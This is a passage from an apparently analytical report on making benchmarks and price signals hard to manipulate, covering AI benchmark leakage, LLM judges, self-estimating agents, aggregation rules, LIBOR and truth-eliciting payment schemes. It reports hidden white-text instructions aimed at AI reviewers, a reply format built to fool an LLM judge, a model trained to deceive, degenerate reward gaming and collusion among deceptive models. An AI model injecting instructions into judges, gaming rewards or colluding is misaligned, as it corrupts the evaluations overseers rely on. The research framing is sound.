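Test scores can also become misleading without anybody trying to cheat. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software. A model gets a description of each bug and has to write a fix, which passes if the software's tests then succeed. The bugs and the programmers' fixes have been public for years, and developers train models on public code, so a model may have seen the fixes before it is tested.

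In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the test's problems. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or the exact wording of some problems, and in one case a model repeated a programmer's comment word for word.

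OpenAI also had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that one of its earlier models did not reliably solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. These flawed problems make up about 82, or 16%, of the whole set, so a model that had never seen the answers could hardly score above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

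The two faults make each other worse. If a problem can't be solved from its description, a model that remembers the original fix has a large advantage. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.2 remembered an option from a software release note, and the hidden tests required that option. An extra point near the top of the ranking might therefore reflect memory more than skill. The audit doesn't show how many points any model gained from leaked answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

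### Language models as judges

SWE-bench can check an answer by running a program, but no program can check a legal memo that way. Having experts read thousands of answers is slow, so many evaluations ask a language model which of two answers is better. The model may favour long answers, whichever answer it reads first, or its own writing. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text.

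Even a moderate bias matters on a close leaderboard. Suppose two models are equally good, and a judge related to one of them chooses that model's answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% win rate corresponds to a 70-point lead. In mid-November 2026, 1st place on Arena was only 37 points ahead of 18th.

An attacker can also write text aimed at the judge. In another 2024 study, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues entered a program that gave every question the same reply, laid out to confuse the judge. It achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used test judged by a GPT-4 model, without answering anything. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, some in white text on a white page, asking AI reviewers for a positive review. Newer judges may resist these particular tricks, but contestants can try others in any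 evaluation where a model reads their text.

### Agents that grade themselves

A buyer with no trustworthy score could ask each agent how likely it is to succeed and what it would charge. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether the answers are good enough to allocate work. Six models read 93 software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a public set related to SWE-bench Verified. Before trying each problem, they estimated their chance of solving it and how much text they would have to process.

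The models solved between 75% and 81% of the problems, but their average estimates of their chances of success ranged from 61% to 93%. Only the two Claude models made better forecasts than they would have by always predicting the average success rate. All six underestimated how many tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge) they would use. Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted about 1,800 and used about 56,000.

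Fradkin and Krishnan turned the estimates into bids. An agent that receives a payment b if it succeeds and loses a penalty of $2 if it fails breaks even when

b = (cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p,

where p is its chance of success. Take three agents that each succeed 80.6% of the time and have costs of 10 cents. One that knew its true chance would bid 61 cents. If it believed its chance was 92.9%, it would bid 26 cents, and if it believed 63.2%, it would bid $1.32. These are the real averages for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, which both solved exactly 80.6% of the problems. In the simulation, each agent bid alone against a secret maximum price, drawn at random between $0 and $1, and won the job if its bid was lower.

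| Model | Problems solved | Average stated chance | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 92.9% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |

Three equally successful models therefore got very different amounts of work. The simulation didn't punish overconfidence, since Gemini also earned the most.

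A market with several bidders would make this worse, for the same reason that the best of 27 variants looks better than it is. Suppose six agents are equally able, and their estimates of their own chances are typically off by 10 percentage points, some too high and some too low. The lowest bid comes from the agent with the highest estimate, which on average is 13 points too high. The buyer therefore keeps hiring the agent that most overrates itself, and agents lose work for being cautious.

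Fradkin and Krishnan saw signs of this when they let the six models bid for 50 real tasks. The market solved 29, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone. In a repeat of the experiment, the market solved only 23, mainly because Gemini bid aggressively and won more tasks that it then failed. A system in which one model assigned the work solved 27. These differences are weak evidence, since two runs of the same market differed by six tasks.

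Showing each model its own track record brought the average estimate close to the true success rate, but profits barely changed, going from 8.5 cents per task to 8.2. An agent that estimates an 80% chance of success on every problem, and solves 80% of them, is accurate on average, but its estimates don't help the buyer decide which problems to send it. These models were from late 2025, and newer ones may estimate their own success better.

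### Defences and what they leave open

Evaluators can defend against leaked answers by writing the test at the last moment. *The Graded Kilobyte* (Sarantinos, 2026), a proposal from the startup Veltisto, suggests that a program generate tasks from a private random seed each time it tests a model. The tasks might use a made-up programming language, so no answers exist beforehand. The evaluator can also compare a familiar version of a task with a new one that is equally hard for people. A model that scores 85% on the familiar version and 82% on the new one has real skill, while one that scores 90% and 40% has probably memorised the answers. Sarantinos hasn't published a test of the idea. Developers can still train on the kinds of task the program produces, and skill with invented languages may not predict skill at the buyer's work. The method also needs tasks with a definite answer, so it can't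 be used for the legal memo.

Even a sound test doesn't show what a seller delivers afterwards. Singh and colleagues noted that the model on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could buy. Sarantinos would therefore mix probes, which are questions with known answers, into about 0.05% of real requests. Suppose a seller switches to a cheaper model that gets 85% of probes right instead of 90%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator needs about 250 probes to have an 80% chance of noticing, which at that rate means 500,000 requests. To notice a drop of one point, it needs about 5,700 probes and 11 million requests. A large intermediary could manage this, but one lab could not. Sarantinos argues that sellers can't learn to recognise the probes. That seems doubtful if the probes are puzzles in invented languages and the customers are asking for help with invoices. A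 seller that could tell them apart would keep its best model for the probes.

When a question has no definite answer, an evaluator can use a different model to judge each comparison. If one judge in five picks a contestant 60% of the time and the others pick it half the time, the contestant wins 52% of the time, and its rating advantage falls from 70 points to 14. Rotating judges also prevents an attacker from writing hidden text for one known judge. It doesn't remove biases that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers, and models from different developers tend to make some of the same mistakes. Sarantinos would instead train one judge on comparisons by human experts and measure its errors on examples it hasn't seen, but using one judge gives attackers a single target.

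To counter selective disclosure, Singh and colleagues propose publishing every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limiting each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. With three variants instead of 27, the best score would exceed the true level by 0.85 standard deviations instead of 2. Publishing all the scores would also let readers see how many attempts a developer made to get its best one. Enforcing the limit requires knowing who owns each entry, since a developer could submit variants through other companies. These rules would also discourage honest developers from testing unfinished models in public.

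Another approach is to let developers choose among their variants however they like, then discard the votes they used and score the chosen model on new ones, since the luck that helped a variant win doesn't carry over to new votes. LMArena planned a weaker version of this. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the model's score would be marked "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. A developer that tested ten would avoid the label, and an agent that reads only the ranking wouldn't see it.

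## Which way of averaging is hardest to manipulate?

An administrator can't see most of the contracts that depend on its signal, so it rarely knows who would like to move it. But it does choose the aggregation rule, and some rules make moving the signal much more expensive than others. The signal is safe from somebody who only wants money if, for every shift Δ,

C(Δ) > R × Δ,

where C(Δ) is the lowest cost of moving the signal by Δ and R is the manipulator's stake. The lab's contract for GPU time had a stake of 10,000 hours, so a 21-cent shift was worth $2,100 and would have to cost more than that to produce.

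Some gains do not grow in proportion to the shift. For example, a lending platform may sell a borrower's collateral as soon as the price crosses a threshold. To deter manipulation, reaching that threshold must cost the manipulator more than the forced sale is worth to it. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, compare the cost of manipulation with the largest gain from a false price that lasts for a given time, and want the cost to be far larger. A wide margin is sensible because a manipulator can secretly increase its stake.

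### Nine inputs and three rules

Hernando-Veciana splits the cost of manipulation into a fixed cost and a variable cost. The manipulator pays the fixed cost f for each input it manipulates, such as the fee for getting a transaction into the right place on a blockchain. The variable cost grows with the distortion, such as the loss from buying at increasingly high prices.

Suppose nine inputs all equal 100, changing one of them by d costs f + cd², and the manipulator wants the signal to equal 101.

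- **Mean.** The distortions have to add up to 9. If the manipulator spreads them equally over m inputs, it raises each by 9/m and pays fm + 81c/m.
- **Trimmed mean, dropping the two highest and two lowest inputs.** Five inputs count, so their distortions have to add up to 5. The two highest don't count, so a manipulator that raises m inputs equally wastes two of them. It has to raise each by 5/(m − 2), for any m from 3 to 7.
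- **Median.** The manipulator has to raise five inputs by 1 each, which costs 5f + 5c.

The table shows the cheapest attack on each rule.

| Costs | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0, c = 1 | 9 (raise nine inputs by 1) | 7 (raise seven by 1) | 5 (raise five by 1) |
| f = 1, c = 0 | 1 (raise one by 9) | 3 (raise three by 5) | 5 (raise five by 1) |
| f = 10, c = 1 | 57 (raise three by 3) | 64 (raise five by 1.67) | 55 (raise five by 1) |

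For the mean in the last row, altering two inputs would cost 20 + 40.5 = 60.5, altering three would cost 30 + 27 = 57, and altering four would cost 40 + 20.25 = 60.25. For the trimmed mean, altering four inputs would cost 65, altering five would cost 63.9, and altering six would cost 69.4.

The middle row also gives the breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs an attacker must control to move the signal as far as they like. It is one input in nine for the mean, three in nine for the trimmed mean and five in nine for the median. For the old dollar LIBOR panel, it was five banks in sixteen.

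*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark* (2026) applies a similar count to AI leaderboards, measuring robustness as the smallest number of test sets a developer must train on to put its model first. Suppose a leaderboard ranks six models by their average win rate over ten test sets. On every set, the leader beats four of the other five models, including the developer's model, which beats three. If training on a set puts the developer's model first there, that model gains two wins and the leader loses one. After three sets the leader still leads by 37 wins to 36, and after four the developer's model leads by 38 to 36, so the robustness is four. Finding this minimum is computationally hard in general, but with ten test sets there are only 1,024 combinations to check.

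### Why the best rule depends on the cost

Hernando-Veciana compares all the rules that return the centre of any symmetric set of inputs. The mean, the median and every trimmed mean do this, so if an attack leaves the inputs symmetric around 101, they all return 101.

Raising all nine inputs by 1 moves any of these rules by 1. With f = 0 and c = 1 this costs 9, so moving any of them by 1 never has to cost more than 9. Moving the mean by 1 costs the full 9, because large distortions cost disproportionately more, which makes it more costly to concentrate the distortion on fewer inputs. So no other symmetric rule can be harder to move than the mean.

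If only fixed costs matter, the manipulator can instead change five inputs, moving one to 101 and four to 102, and leave the other four at 100. These inputs are also symmetric around 101. Moving the median requires changing at least five inputs, so no symmetric rule is harder to manipulate than the median in this case.

When both costs matter, that second attack costs 50 + 1 + 4 × 4 = 67 with f = 10 and c = 1. The trimmed mean, at 64, comes close to this ceiling. Trimming works here because a manipulator attacking the mean saves on fixed costs by making large changes to a few inputs, and a rule that discards the most extreme inputs wastes part of that effort. With many inputs that all start at the same value, Hernando-Veciana finds the best share to drop at each end:

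τ = ½ × [1 − (marginal cost at 2Δ) / (average cost per unit at 2Δ)].

In the example, 2Δ is 2. The marginal cost at that point is 4, and the average cost per unit is (10 + 4)/2 = 7. This gives τ = ½ × (1 − 4/7) = 0.21, or about two inputs out of nine. A higher fixed cost calls for more trimming.

Administrators in traditional finance mostly use means, with or without trimming, while blockchain oracles mostly use medians, possibly because manipulators face different costs in the two settings. A currency dealer pays more the further it moves the rate, while an attacker with a flash loan pays mainly for each transaction.

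### Small shifts and large ones

The best rule also depends on how far the manipulator wants to move the average. The table keeps f = 10 and c = 1 and adds the cost of the cheapest symmetric attack. No symmetric rule can make manipulation cost more than this.

| Shift | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 46 | 51 | 54 |
| 1 | 57 | 64 | 55 | 67 |
| 2 | 114 | 98 | 70 | 118 |

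The median is the best of the three against a small push, and the mean is the best against a large one. An administrator worried about someone pushing a price across a liquidation threshold 0.5 away should therefore prefer the median. If a contract pays in proportion to the shift, the manipulator can choose whichever shift is most profitable. With these costs, no shift is profitable until the stake exceeds about 57 for the mean, 44 for the trimmed mean and 32 for the median. No symmetric rule can do better than 57, because raising all nine inputs by 3.16 costs 180 and moves the output of any such rule by 3.16.

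That result depends on larger distortions costing more. If size doesn't affect the cost, a manipulator can move the mean any distance by changing one input, and the median any distance by changing five. A large enough shift is then profitable under every rule, unless the contract caps its payout.

### What it costs to move a real price

The example assumes a squared cost for convenience. Müller and colleagues worked out the cost for the automated pools that many blockchain exchanges use. A pool holds two assets, and a program lets anyone swap one for the other as long as the product of the two amounts stays the same. The price is the ratio of the amounts.

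Take a pool with 1 million tokens and $1 million, so that a token costs $1. To double the price, an attacker pays in $414,000 and takes out 293,000 tokens. The pool then holds $1.414 million and 707,000 tokens, which makes the price $2. The attacker's tokens are worth $293,000 at the true price, so it has lost $121,000. In general, multiplying the price by r costs

D × (√r + 1/√r − 2),

where D is the number of dollars in the pool. Raising this pool's price by 10% costs about $2,270, and raising it tenfold costs $1.48 million.

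The formula assumes that the attacker can't undo its trade, because other traders will have sold into the pool and brought the price back down. An attacker that reverses its trade before anybody reacts loses only the trading fees. With a 0.3% fee, doubling the price and restoring it costs about $1,760 in Hernando-Veciana's version of the calculation, roughly a seventieth of the cost when the trade can't be undone. Each further step in price costs this attacker less than the one before, so some trimming is best even without fixed costs. An oracle that can be fooled only if the price stays false for several minutes is much safer than one that reads the price once, because other traders have time to trade against the attacker and take its money.

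If traders keep the prices in all the pools equal, the choice of average doesn't matter. The attacker has to move the price in every pool, and the cost depends only on how much money the pools hold in total.

### Giving more weight to inputs that are hard to fake

Inputs often differ in how much they cost to falsify. Suppose distorting an input costs the same however large the distortion is, and that this cost is 1 for each of five inputs from thin markets and 10 for each of four inputs from busy markets. A manipulator can move the plain median for 5 by distorting the five cheap inputs. If the administrator instead uses a median that weights each input by its fixed cost, the total weight is 45 and the manipulator has to distort inputs with at least 22.5 of it. The cheapest way is to distort two expensive inputs and three cheap ones, for 23. Hernando-Veciana shows that these weights are the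 best possible for this kind of cost. If the cost depends only on the size of the distortion and is convex, the best rule is a mean that weights each input by the marginal cost of distorting it.

Müller and colleagues reach a similar result for pools. Weighting each pool by the money it holds is the best choice for a median whatever the size of the shift, but for a mean only when the shift is small. Suppose one pool holds $99.9 million and another $100,000, so the small one gets a weight of 0.1%. An attacker who wants to double the weighted mean can leave the large pool alone and multiply the price in the small pool by 1,001, which costs about $3 million. If the administrator ignored the small pool, the attacker would have to double the price in the large one, which would cost $12.1 million. Including the small pool therefore makes the signal about four times cheaper to attack, despite its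 tiny weight.

A weighted median resists this attack because the large pool holds most of the weight. But the median is then the large pool's price, whatever the other sources report. An administrator can cap weights, as CF Benchmarks' draft GPU index does by limiting each provider to a quarter of the total, but a cap shifts weight towards smaller sources, which are probably easier to falsify.

### Why volume-weighted averages are so common

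When a price is calculated from individual trades, the obvious measure of what it costs to fake a trade is its size. The World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust*, in which Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak summarise their research, mentions that oil traders reportedly sold a small amount at a loss to lower a published price, then bought shiploads at that price.

Suppose an administrator takes a simple average of 100 trades, and a manipulator with a stake of 10,000 units buys one unit for $1 too much. The manipulator loses $1 on the trade but raises the average by a cent and gains $100. Duffie and Dworczak therefore give almost no weight to tiny trades. Their weights rise with trade size but level off for large trades, because a trader making a very large trade at an odd price may have an unusually large stake.

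Flat weights also reward traders for splitting orders. Suppose a trade's weight equals its size up to 10 units and stays at 10 after that. A trader buying 100 units gets a weight of 10 for one order but a total of 100 for ten orders of 10. If weights instead rose faster than size, traders would gain by combining orders. Only weights proportional to size remove both incentives, and they produce the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP. In the 2014 version of their research, Duffie and Dworczak showed that VWAP is the most accurate unbiased linear rule when the administrator can't detect or deter splitting. In *Robust benchmark design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2021) also found a single linear rule that withstands a certain form of collusion between traders, which provides another justification for VWAP. Trading programs can easily split an order into thousands of pieces, so an administrator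 who expects many of them should probably assume it can't detect or deter splitting.

If a manipulator can choose its price, buying q units at d above the market price costs it qd and raises VWAP by qd/V, where V is the total volume including those q units. Raising VWAP by Δ therefore costs VΔ, so manipulation is profitable whenever the stake R is larger than V. Changing the weights cannot easily fix a benchmark whose contracts cover far more units than people trade, as was the case when interest-rate swaps depended on the small market for loans between banks.

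Duffie and Dworczak conclude that administrators usually can't eliminate manipulation, and that the most accurate benchmark would tolerate some of it even if they could. Suppose a market has 100 trades a day, each with an independent random error of 10 cents, and only the four largest are too expensive to fake. A benchmark using only those four has a typical error of 10/√4 = 5 cents, while one using all 100 has a typical error of 1 cent on days without manipulation. If somebody also shifts the second benchmark by 3 cents on one day in twenty, its average squared error is 1 + 9/20 = 1.45, compared with 25 for the benchmark nobody can manipulate.

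Jarrow and Li (2022) favour an equally weighted average over VWAP. They model a large trader who deals in both an asset and derivatives on it, and find that VWAP encourages manipulation, partly because volumes are random and partly because the large trader has more effect on the price. An administrator who weighted every trade equally would need a minimum trade size to prevent the oil traders' trick.

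### Longer windows

A benchmark that uses only the last price of the day gives a dealer a reason to save its orders for the end. Suppose a client has agreed to pay the closing price for 100,000 shares, which the dealer has to buy over the last two hours of the day. The price starts at $10, and every 10,000 shares the dealer buys in an hour raise that hour's price by one cent. If the dealer buys half in each hour, it pays $10.05 a share, which is also the closing price. If it buys 25,000 shares and then 75,000, it pays $10.0625 on average, but the closing price is $10.075, so it makes a profit of $1,250.

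Under a contract that pays VWAP over the two hours, the same plan loses the dealer $833. The benchmark is only $10.0542, because the other traders' volume dilutes the dealer's effect on it. Baldauf, Frei and Mollner (2020), in *Principal Trading Arrangements*, show that the VWAP contract is best for the client if the dealer's effect on the price is temporary and the dealer can predict trading volumes. They also describe a client who agreed to exchange $3.5 billion for pounds at the benchmark rate and alleged that its dealer, HSBC, had manipulated the rate by trading heavily while it was being set.

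The administrator of the 4 pm London exchange rate lengthened its window from one minute to five in 2015. Under the VWAP calculation above, a window with five times the volume can withstand a manipulator with five times the stake. The real gain was probably smaller, because trading is usually busiest near 4 pm. *Fixing the Fix*, a 2018 FCA study, found that the benchmark became more efficient and more robust after the change. Prices that jump during the window and then return are one sign of manipulation. According to FX Markets' *Fix participation shifted after scandal, says FCA*, these reversals declined gradually after the first reports of rigging in 2013 and disappeared after 2015. The decline began before the window changed, so publicity and investigations probably caused some of it.

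The longer window made the benchmark rate harder to match for people who need to trade at it. A fund's trader can come close to the average of one minute's prices by trading during that minute, but prices have more time to move over five minutes. Finance Magnates' *FCA: Regulation Has Had Negligible Effect on FX Benchmark* reported that firms' ability to match the rate fell seven- to tenfold.

Roel Oomen and Johannes Muhle-Karbe compared three ways of calculating a currency benchmark over windows of one, five and twenty minutes. *Quants dive into FX fixing windows debate* reports that the results depended far more on the window's length than on how prices were weighted. Longer windows reduced the market impact of dealers' trades but made their profits riskier. The Full FX's *FX Fixes* adds that a wider window lowers clients' costs, but that dealers can expect to lose money on smaller transactions.

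A window may have to cover several days when trades are scarce. Duffie, Skeie and Vickery tested multi-day windows on records of bank borrowing in *A sampling-window approach to transactions-based Libor fixing*. Averaging over more days reduces random error but makes the signal stale. Suppose one day's trades give a rate with a typical error of 10 basis points, and the true rate is rising by 2 basis points a day. A four-day average has a random error of 10/√4 = 5 basis points and lags by 1.5 days, or 3 basis points, for a combined error of √(25 + 9) = 5.8. A ten-day average lags by 9 basis points and has a combined error of 9.5, only slightly better than the one-day error of 10.

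Duffie and Stein describe a prototype for LIBOR that lengthens the window only for banks that did not borrow that day. A bank that did borrow has its rate counted at full weight. Otherwise, the formula uses the rate on the bank's most recent loan, with less weight as the loan gets older. However, a false trade by a bank that seldom borrows would stay in the benchmark until the bank's next loan.

### Majorities and copies

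Averaging forces a manipulator to falsify more inputs, but this helps little when falsifying each one is very easy, as it was for a bank choosing its LIBOR submission. Averaging also fails once one party controls most of the inputs. Suppose four inputs read 100 and five read 102. Either the true value is 100 and five inputs have been falsified, or it is 102 and four have been. A formula that treats the inputs alike gives the same answer in both cases, so it cannot be right in both. To tell the cases apart, the administrator has to know something about who supplied the inputs.

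Copies of one model can form a majority without anybody noticing. Hernando-Veciana charges the fixed cost once per input, which is reasonable on a blockchain, where an attacker has to arrange a separate transaction for each price. But if nine language models judge a contest and five of them are the same model, a sentence that misleads one copy misleads all five, so the attacker incurs the fixed cost only once for them. With f = 10 and c = 1, moving the median by 1 then costs 10 + 5 = 15 instead of 55. If the administrator knows about the copies and gives them one shared vote, five votes remain and the attacker has to change three, which costs 33.

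Even without an attacker, if all five copies make the same mistake, their answer becomes the median, however accurate the other four participants are. Giving each model family one vote prevents this, but only if the administrator knows which model each participant runs.

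## Can reporters be paid to tell the truth?

Besides averaging the reports it receives, an administrator can pay reporters in a way that makes honest reports the most profitable. This is easiest when everyone later learns the right answer.

### When the answer becomes known

Suppose an agent reports the probability that a provider will deliver its chips on time, and the administrator publishes that number. Under a quadratic scoring rule, the reporter pays a penalty of

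k(q − x)²,

where q is the report, x is 1 if the chips arrive on time and 0 if they don't, and k sets the size of the penalty. If the reporter believes the probability is p, it expects to pay

k(q − p)² + kp(1 − p).

Suppose a reporter believes an event has probability p and reports q, then pays k(1 − q)² if the event happens and kq² if it doesn't. The reporter's average payment is k(q − p)² + kp(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the reporter does best by setting q equal to p. If k is $10,000 and p is 0.60, reporting 0.60 costs $2,400 on average and reporting 0.70 costs $2,500.

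Now suppose the reporter also has a stake V in the published number. It maximises Vq − k(q − p)², so its best report is

q = p + V/(2k).

If V is $1,000, the reporter gains $10 for each percentage point the number rises. With k at $10,000, the bias is 1,000/20,000 = 0.05, so the reporter gives 0.65 instead of 0.60. The false report earns it $50 and costs it $25 in extra penalties. The bias doubles if the stake doubles, so the penalty has to grow with the stake. To keep the bias to 0.01, k has to be 50 times V, or $50,000. Youle's formula for a bank's LIBOR submission has the same form, with the risk of getting caught in place of the penalty.

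At that scale, an honest reporter who believes the probability is 0.60 expects to pay $12,000, so nobody would volunteer. The administrator can instead pay reporters for how much they improve on an earlier forecast, which leaves the incentives unchanged. If the last forecast was 0.55, an honest report of 0.60 earns $125 on average. But the reporter still loses $2,875 if the chips arrive late, so it needs enough money to cover that loss.

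Averaging reports also reduces the bias. If the published number is the mean of ten reports, each reporter moves it only a tenth as much, and with k at $10,000 the bias falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The administrator could subtract the bias, but it rarely knows V.

### A rate the bank may have to lend at

When a bank doesn't borrow on a given day, nobody learns the rate at which it could have borrowed. But because there is a market for loans, an administrator can make banks act on their answers. *A Mechanism for LIBOR* (Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman, 2017) proposes asking each bank for the lowest rate at which it would lend a fixed sum to each other bank on the panel. The administrator then draws a threshold rate at random. A bank that stated a rate at or below the threshold may have to make the loan, at the threshold rate rather than the rate it stated.

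Suppose a bank would break even by lending $100 million for three months at 5.00%. If it states 5.10% and the threshold is 5.06%, it misses a loan at 5.06% that would have earned it $15,000. If it states 4.90% and the threshold is 4.94%, it has to lend at 4.94% and loses $15,000. The stated rate determines only whether the bank lends, so the bank can't gain by stating anything other than 5.00%. The loan goes to the administrator, which repays it only if a similar loan to the named bank would have been repaid, so no bank has to borrow.

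The administrator bears the cost. If the market rate is 5.00% and the threshold is 5.50%, the administrator overpays by $125,000 on that loan. It could save money by drawing thresholds only from a narrow range around the market rate, but a reporter loses nothing by lying if the threshold can't fall between the lie and the truth. Coulter and colleagues therefore require every rate to have some chance of being drawn.

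The incentive is also weak. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of one percentage point, a bank that overstates its rate by ten basis points has a 10% chance of missing a profitable loan, and loses $12,500 on average when it does. The expected cost of the lie is therefore about $1,250. A bank with $100 billion of contracts on three-month LIBOR gains $2.5 million from each basis point LIBOR moves in its favor, so it would accept that cost if the stated rates determined LIBOR.

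Coulter and colleagues propose that the administrator compute LIBOR from real loans and use the rates banks state only to check those loans. If a bank's borrowing rate looks suspicious against the other banks' stated rates, the administrator fines it by an amount that grows with the square of the gap. In the model, this fine adds to the cost of borrowing at a bad rate, and a fine on the same scale as that cost halves the average distortion. Coulter and colleagues would set the fine as high as the law or the industry allows.

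The proposal would also compute LIBOR directly from the stated rates when there are hardly any loans, as in a crisis. Banks would then have a stake in their answers again, and the random loans would have to be very large to outweigh it. Banks that deal with one another every day could also agree to report false rates and punish any bank that broke the agreement.

The same method could test the quotes in a GPU index. The administrator would draw a random price and buy an hour from a provider that had offered to rent for less.

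### Paying for reports that predict other reports

A customer's opinion of a provider can't be checked against a later outcome or a market. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed paying each rater according to how well its report predicts another rater's. They called this method peer prediction.

Suppose half of all providers are good and half are bad. A customer has a good experience with 80% of jobs at a good provider and 20% at a bad one. A customer who had a good experience can work out that another customer of the same provider had one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a bad experience the probability is 0.32. The administrator knows these figures too. It treats a report of "good" as a forecast of 0.68 and a report of "bad" as a forecast of 0.32, and pays the rater

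$10 × [1 − (forecast − x)²],

where x is 1 if the other rater reports "good" and 0 otherwise. If the other rater is honest, a customer with a good experience expects $7.82 for saying so and $6.53 for lying. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium, although nobody ever finds out whether the provider was good.

But if everybody always says "good", each rater earns $8.98, more than honest raters do. A customer who reports a bad experience while everybody else says "good" gets only $5.38, so always saying "good" is also an equilibrium, and nobody has to try the service. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) points out that the honest equilibrium typically doesn't pay best.

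In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which paid workers played a repeated game. Under some payment rules, the workers learned to coordinate on an answer that carried no information. A later experiment with simpler payments did not find such coordination, but there is still little evidence that peer prediction makes people more truthful.

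The theory also simplifies what raters know. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) argue in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* that people usually observe more than they can report. A customer who lost three hours out of a hundred must decide whether that counts as "good", and its expected payment depends on what it thinks other customers would call "good".

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004) introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, doesn't require the administrator to know any probabilities in advance. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. The scheme rewards accurate predictions, as well as answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of customers say a provider was bad and 70% say it was good, while the geometric means of their predictions were 20% and 78% (geometric means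 don't have to add up to 100%). A respondent who answered "bad" earns ln(30/20) = 0.41 points for that answer, and one who answered "good" gets ln(70/78) = −0.11.

Honesty pays because a customer who had a bad experience has evidence that the others lack, and so expects bad experiences to be more common than the others predict. If everybody gives the same answer and predicts that they will, each earns ln(1) = 0. In the standard version all the scores add up to zero, so honest respondents also earn zero on average. The payments therefore give a group no reason to start agreeing on an uninformative answer, or to stop.

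### Language models as reporters

Prelec's guarantee holds only for large groups, which are easy to produce with a language model. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the truth serum as a training reward to stop a model from agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each of 800 true-or-false questions, a small model wrote 64 responses to a prompt that included a user's opinion. Each response gave an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". The researchers scored the responses against one another and never showed the model a correct answer.

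Before training, the model changed its answer on 23% of test questions when the user expressed an opinion. After training, it changed its answer on 4%, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training the same model on correct answers instead reduced the rate of changed answers to 5%.

The incentive for honesty may not have caused this. When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded only the predictions, which gives the model no direct reason to change its answers, the model improved almost as much. A variant of the truth serum with a stronger guarantee for small groups didn't help at all. On the same questions, three of the four other models they tried barely improved. Two training runs produced models that gave the same answer to every question, and these models appeared to resist pressure perfectly because their answers never changed.

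Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a small "expert" model to score the answers of larger ones. The expert estimates how likely model B's answer is, then reads model A's answer and estimates again. Model A's score is the natural logarithm of the second estimate divided by the first. If its answer raises the probability from 20% to 60%, it scores ln(3) = 1.10. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, which made it much less accurate. Retraining it on answers that scored well recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

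The method's usefulness varied by subject. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 across topics in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With four models answering and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one model was deceptive, but better when two or three were. A much smaller expert worked better with two deceptive models and gave mixed results with three. Qiu and colleagues leave open how to guard against models that collude.

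Another method removes the reward for always giving the same answer. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), several language models judge whether another model's answers are correct. For each pair of judges, the method counts how often both said "right" (a), how often both said "wrong" (d), and how often they disagreed in each direction (b and c). It computes ad − bc for two separate batches of answers and multiplies the results. Suppose that in each batch of ten, two judges agree on "right" four times and on "wrong" four times, and disagree once in each direction. Each batch gives 16 − 1 = 15, so each judge earns 15 × 15 = 225. A judge that always says "right" gets 0 in both batches and earns nothing. A judge that reverses all its verdicts gets −15 twice and still earns 225, so the reward can't distinguish an honest judge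 from one that always lies. Chen and colleagues found that the method improved accuracy by more than 10% over earlier methods on standard tests.

All these schemes reward reports for the information they give about other reports, and language models often make the same mistakes. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examined how often repeated answers from one model agree on something false. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share of wrong consensus was between 42% and 60% in four set-ups. A simulation with independent errors and equally difficult questions predicted less than 1% in three of them. These schemes can at best draw out a model's real opinion, and they will reward it well for honestly reporting a mistake it shares with its peers.

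### Paying voters who match the majority

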